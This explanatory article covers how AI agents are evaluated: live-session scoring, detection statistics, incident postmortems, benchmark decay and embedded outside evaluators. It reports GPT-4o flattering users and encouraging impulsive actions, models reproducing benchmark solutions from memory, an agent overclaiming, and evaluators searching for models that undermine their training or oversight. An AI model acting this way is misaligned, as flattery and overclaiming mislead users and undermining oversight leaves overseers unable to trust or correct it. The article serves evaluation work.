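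| Sampled live sessions, LLM judge | Does each statement match what the tools returned? | Did the agent resolve the request? |
| Sampled live sessions, people | Where did the first mistake occur? | Was this good service? |

The live rows don't include a comparison with a reference state because live requests don't have one. The shop's database records the $80 refund, but not that the correct amount was $72. The coded check in the second row instead compares the amount agreed with the amount paid in the same session. It would miss the error if the agent had calculated $80 at the start and the customer had accepted it.

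Later events can fill part of the gap. If a customer comes back the next day about the same lamp, the first session probably failed. But this evidence arrives late, and a customer who was overpaid has little reason to complain.

A team can also run prepared tasks continuously against the live service, using test accounts. These tasks have reference states and can reveal a broken server or tool on the day it breaks. They can't reveal new kinds of request, so they supplement the scoring of real sessions.

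### Faults that got past the tests

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was a chat model, not an agent, but the update went through most of the stages above. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline tests generally looked good and that the small group of users in the trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began restoring the old version on Monday.

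Live use exposed in days what the offline tests had missed. The trial release was also an online evaluation, but its results wrongly favoured the update because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like agreement. OpenAI had also begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this update, so it used similar feedback to train the model and then to approve it. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when trial results look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

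Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse. The first began on August 5 and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, a month after the fault began.

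Anthropic's tests didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Outcome scores miss these mistakes because a session still passes if the agent makes an error and then fixes it. Scoring each step might have revealed a rise in errors before it affected results, although Anthropic didn't test this.

A third case, from 2026, involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

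- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. Its tests had correctly shown slightly worse results on most tasks, but it misjudged whether users would accept the trade. It reversed the change on April 7.
- A change on March 26 was meant to discard old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after an hour's break. Because of a bug, the software discarded it on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and the company fixed it on April 10.
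- On April 16 a new instruction limited the length of Claude's messages. Weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

More testing before release could have caught the third fault, which a wider test suite later detected. Catching the second would have required a test session left idle for an hour, which few people would think to write. No additional test would have prevented the first, because the tests had measured the loss and Anthropic wrongly decided it was acceptable. Anthropic now runs a broad suite for each model on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It has also promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that could make the agent less capable.

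These accounts are strong evidence that a team needs some signal from live use, but weaker evidence for automated live scoring, because users' complaints led to the investigation in both of Anthropic's cases. Companies also have more reason to write about faults that reached customers than about faults their tests stopped, so the cases can't show what share of faults offline tests miss.

### A benchmark that expired

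A fixed test can stop working even if nobody changes it. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and the company had kept 500. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation" that the task description didn't mention, so a working solution that used another name would fail.

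OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, were flawed. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the leading models had almost no room left to improve by solving sound tasks.

The models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced details of tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

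OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on July 8, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

A company's private test is less likely to end up in a model's training data, but it can still become too easy. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, which makes code-review software. Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its own tests asked for code in a single attempt and didn't show the model's gains on longer tasks, so it had to build a new set of tests to measure them. A team in this position can keep its old tasks as a regression suite and add harder ones. It should run at least one version of the agent on both sets, so that it doesn't mistake a difference between the tests for a change in the agent.

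### How many sessions it takes to notice a decline

Suppose the refund agent's success rate falls from 90% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a test at the 5% significance level, the shop needs this many graded sessions from before the change and as many again from after it:

sessions per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680.

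The shop needs more sessions if it relies on uncorrected verdicts from an LLM judge. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would show only a fall from 84% to 81%.

| Success rate falls from 90% to | Sessions per period, graded by people | Sessions per period, graded by this judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 670 |
| 85% | 680 | 2,500 |
| 88% | 3,800 | 15,000 |

At five minutes per session, 680 human verdicts take 57 hours. OSWorld-Pro's judge cost 82 cents per session, and at that rate the judge's 2,500 verdicts would cost about $2,000. The last column also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both periods.

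Trial releases are slow for the same reason. Say the shop handles 2,000 refunds a week and sends 5% of them, or 100, to the new version. The new version needs only about 415 sessions to reveal a five-point decline, because the old version provides so many for comparison, but collecting them still takes over four weeks. A trial of a few days can catch only a much larger decline.

Repeated checking creates the opposite problem, false alarms. Suppose the shop tests 20 types of request separately, each at the 5% level, and nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the significance level by 20 brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but each type then needs about 1,300 sessions per period instead of 680.

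An option that needs fewer sessions is to recheck only the types that raise an alarm, using fresh sessions from both periods, and to act if the second test also shows a fall. The chance of a false alarm across all 20 types is again about 5%, but the chance of confirming a real five-point fall drops from 80% to 64% because both tests must detect it.

An overall success rate is a poor way to look for rare faults. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests at first. If a fault ruined that share of sessions, a 90% success rate would fall to 89.3%, and the shop would need about 28,000 sessions per period to detect the drop. But if the fault has a symptom that never appears otherwise, such as Thai characters in an English answer, a coded check needs only about 370 sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Another of Anthropic's three faults in 2025 did produce Thai characters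 in English answers, and the company has added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

### Continuous evaluation of one live agent

This arithmetic assumes that sessions are independent, but live sessions often aren't. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) used logs from SharpInsight, their team's agent for answering business questions and writing long reports in Chinese, to measure how much this matters. They first removed the 16.1% of turns that came from a test account or clicks on suggested prompts, which left 4,393 sessions by 1,136 users.

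They score four levels: single calls, turns, sessions, and everything a user does over a longer period. The agent failed to deliver an answer on 3.6% of turns, which affected 5.6% of sessions and 10.3% of users. The higher levels also revealed problems that the lower ones missed. They closely examined 107 sessions, chosen to include many difficult ones. Checks on whether the agent had run correctly flagged only 6 of these sessions. Adding checks on the answers, users' reactions and the agent's rules raised the total to 55.

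Ren and Ahn then designed a gate that would block a new version if any of seven measures, such as the failure rate or the response time, got worse. To find out how often it would wrongly block a version, they randomly split the users into two halves 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any alarm was false. When they treated each turn as independent, at least one measure triggered a false alarm in 98% of the splits, compared with about 28% expected from seven independent tests. The rate was higher because turns by the same user resemble each other, so a few heavy users could shift a whole measure.

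They fixed this by grouping turns by user and setting each measure's threshold on half of the splits. The false-alarm rate on the other half was 4.5%. They then planted faults in the logs of half the users and found that the change had also made the gate less sensitive. For the gate to detect a decline 80% of the time, the failure rate had to rise by 3.2 percentage points, nearly doubling. The share of turns followed by a repeated request had to rise by 18.1 points, so a team with this much traffic would still ship many smaller declines.

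The study also found a serious error in its own grading. To save money, the first version of the system showed its judge only the beginning and end of long answers, typically about 6% of a report. Based on these excerpts, about 90% of the reports appeared free of contradictions. When the judge read 20 of them in full, it found contradictions in 19.

Ren and Ahn have not yet used the gate on a real release or tested whether their proposed repairs help users. The system's judges were two Claude models, and there were no human labels to check their judgements against. The experiment is good evidence that a team can control false alarms on live data, but it doesn't show that the full cycle makes an agent better.

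### Cost, privacy, noise and a changing judge

Cost is the most obvious objection to scoring sessions indefinitely. A team can limit it by running coded checks on everything and using judges and people only on samples. A simple system rereads the whole conversation whenever a new message arrives, so the team can also save work by grading only the new turn. Ren and Ahn estimate from their logs that this would cut the number of turns graded from 28,044 to 8,537. Human time is harder to save, and a small shop may never have enough refunds or reviewers to detect a five-point fall within a month. It would do better to concentrate on serious faults that a coded check can recognise.

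Privacy is a harder problem, because live transcripts contain names, addresses and sometimes medical or financial details. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's rules limited when its engineers could look at conversations, especially ones that users hadn't reported. Anthropic says this protected users but kept engineers from seeing the sessions they needed to reproduce the faults. It promised better tools for investigating the conversations that users choose to report, and continuous tests on its production systems that don't require anyone to read private conversations. It didn't propose dropping the rules. A team that relies on reports will learn little about customers who leave without complaining.

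Signals from live use can also mislead. SharpInsight's users came back within a week more often after a failure (79.1%) than after other sessions (60.4%), probably because many of them still needed an answer. A team that treated returning as a sign of satisfaction would have scored the failed sessions higher. When Ren and Ahn stopped counting visits in which the user repeated the previous request, the difference disappeared. That doesn't prove that the new measure tracks satisfaction, because it leaves out the visits that failures cause. Ratings can mislead too, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. The best defence is to compare each signal with human labels before relying on it.

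Finally, the judge may change while the agent stays the same. Ren and Ahn asked two models whether the agent had overclaimed. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 53 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 15. If a team had switched from Opus to Sonnet, overclaiming would have appeared to fall by about 70%. The two models agreed more when they answered narrow questions, such as whether the user had repeated a request, and fixed rules turned the answers into a verdict. Kappa between them was then 0.81, compared with 0.63 when each model gave the verdict directly.

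A team should record which judge model and prompt produced each score, and keep a fixed set of old sessions to regrade whenever either changes. Because the sessions stay the same, any shift in their scores comes from the judge. The team still needs new human labels to check how well the judge grades the current agent.

### Outside evaluators who stay

Customers and governments can't score a company's live or internal systems. Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model briefly, just before release. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through the same kind of connection customers use. The tasks weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do, and METR relied partly on a little extra information from Anthropic.

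Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and depend on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. It cites an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack happened well before there was a final version to test. Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it does this kind of work for AI companies, but the point about timing still holds.

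Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information.

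The first results show how much that condition matters. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

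A committee of the UK Parliament then asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused in a letter on December 4, because the missing material could help other AI developers move faster. White acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but no reason to withhold it from the committee, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

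OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Both projects are temporary, though they last longer than a test before release and bring the assessors closer to the work.

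OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI answered that the assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

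Publication was contentious from the start. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. But Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that a good evaluation depends on evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports. A fixed test that a second evaluator could rerun would give outsiders one way to check a finding when the company won't release the evidence behind it.
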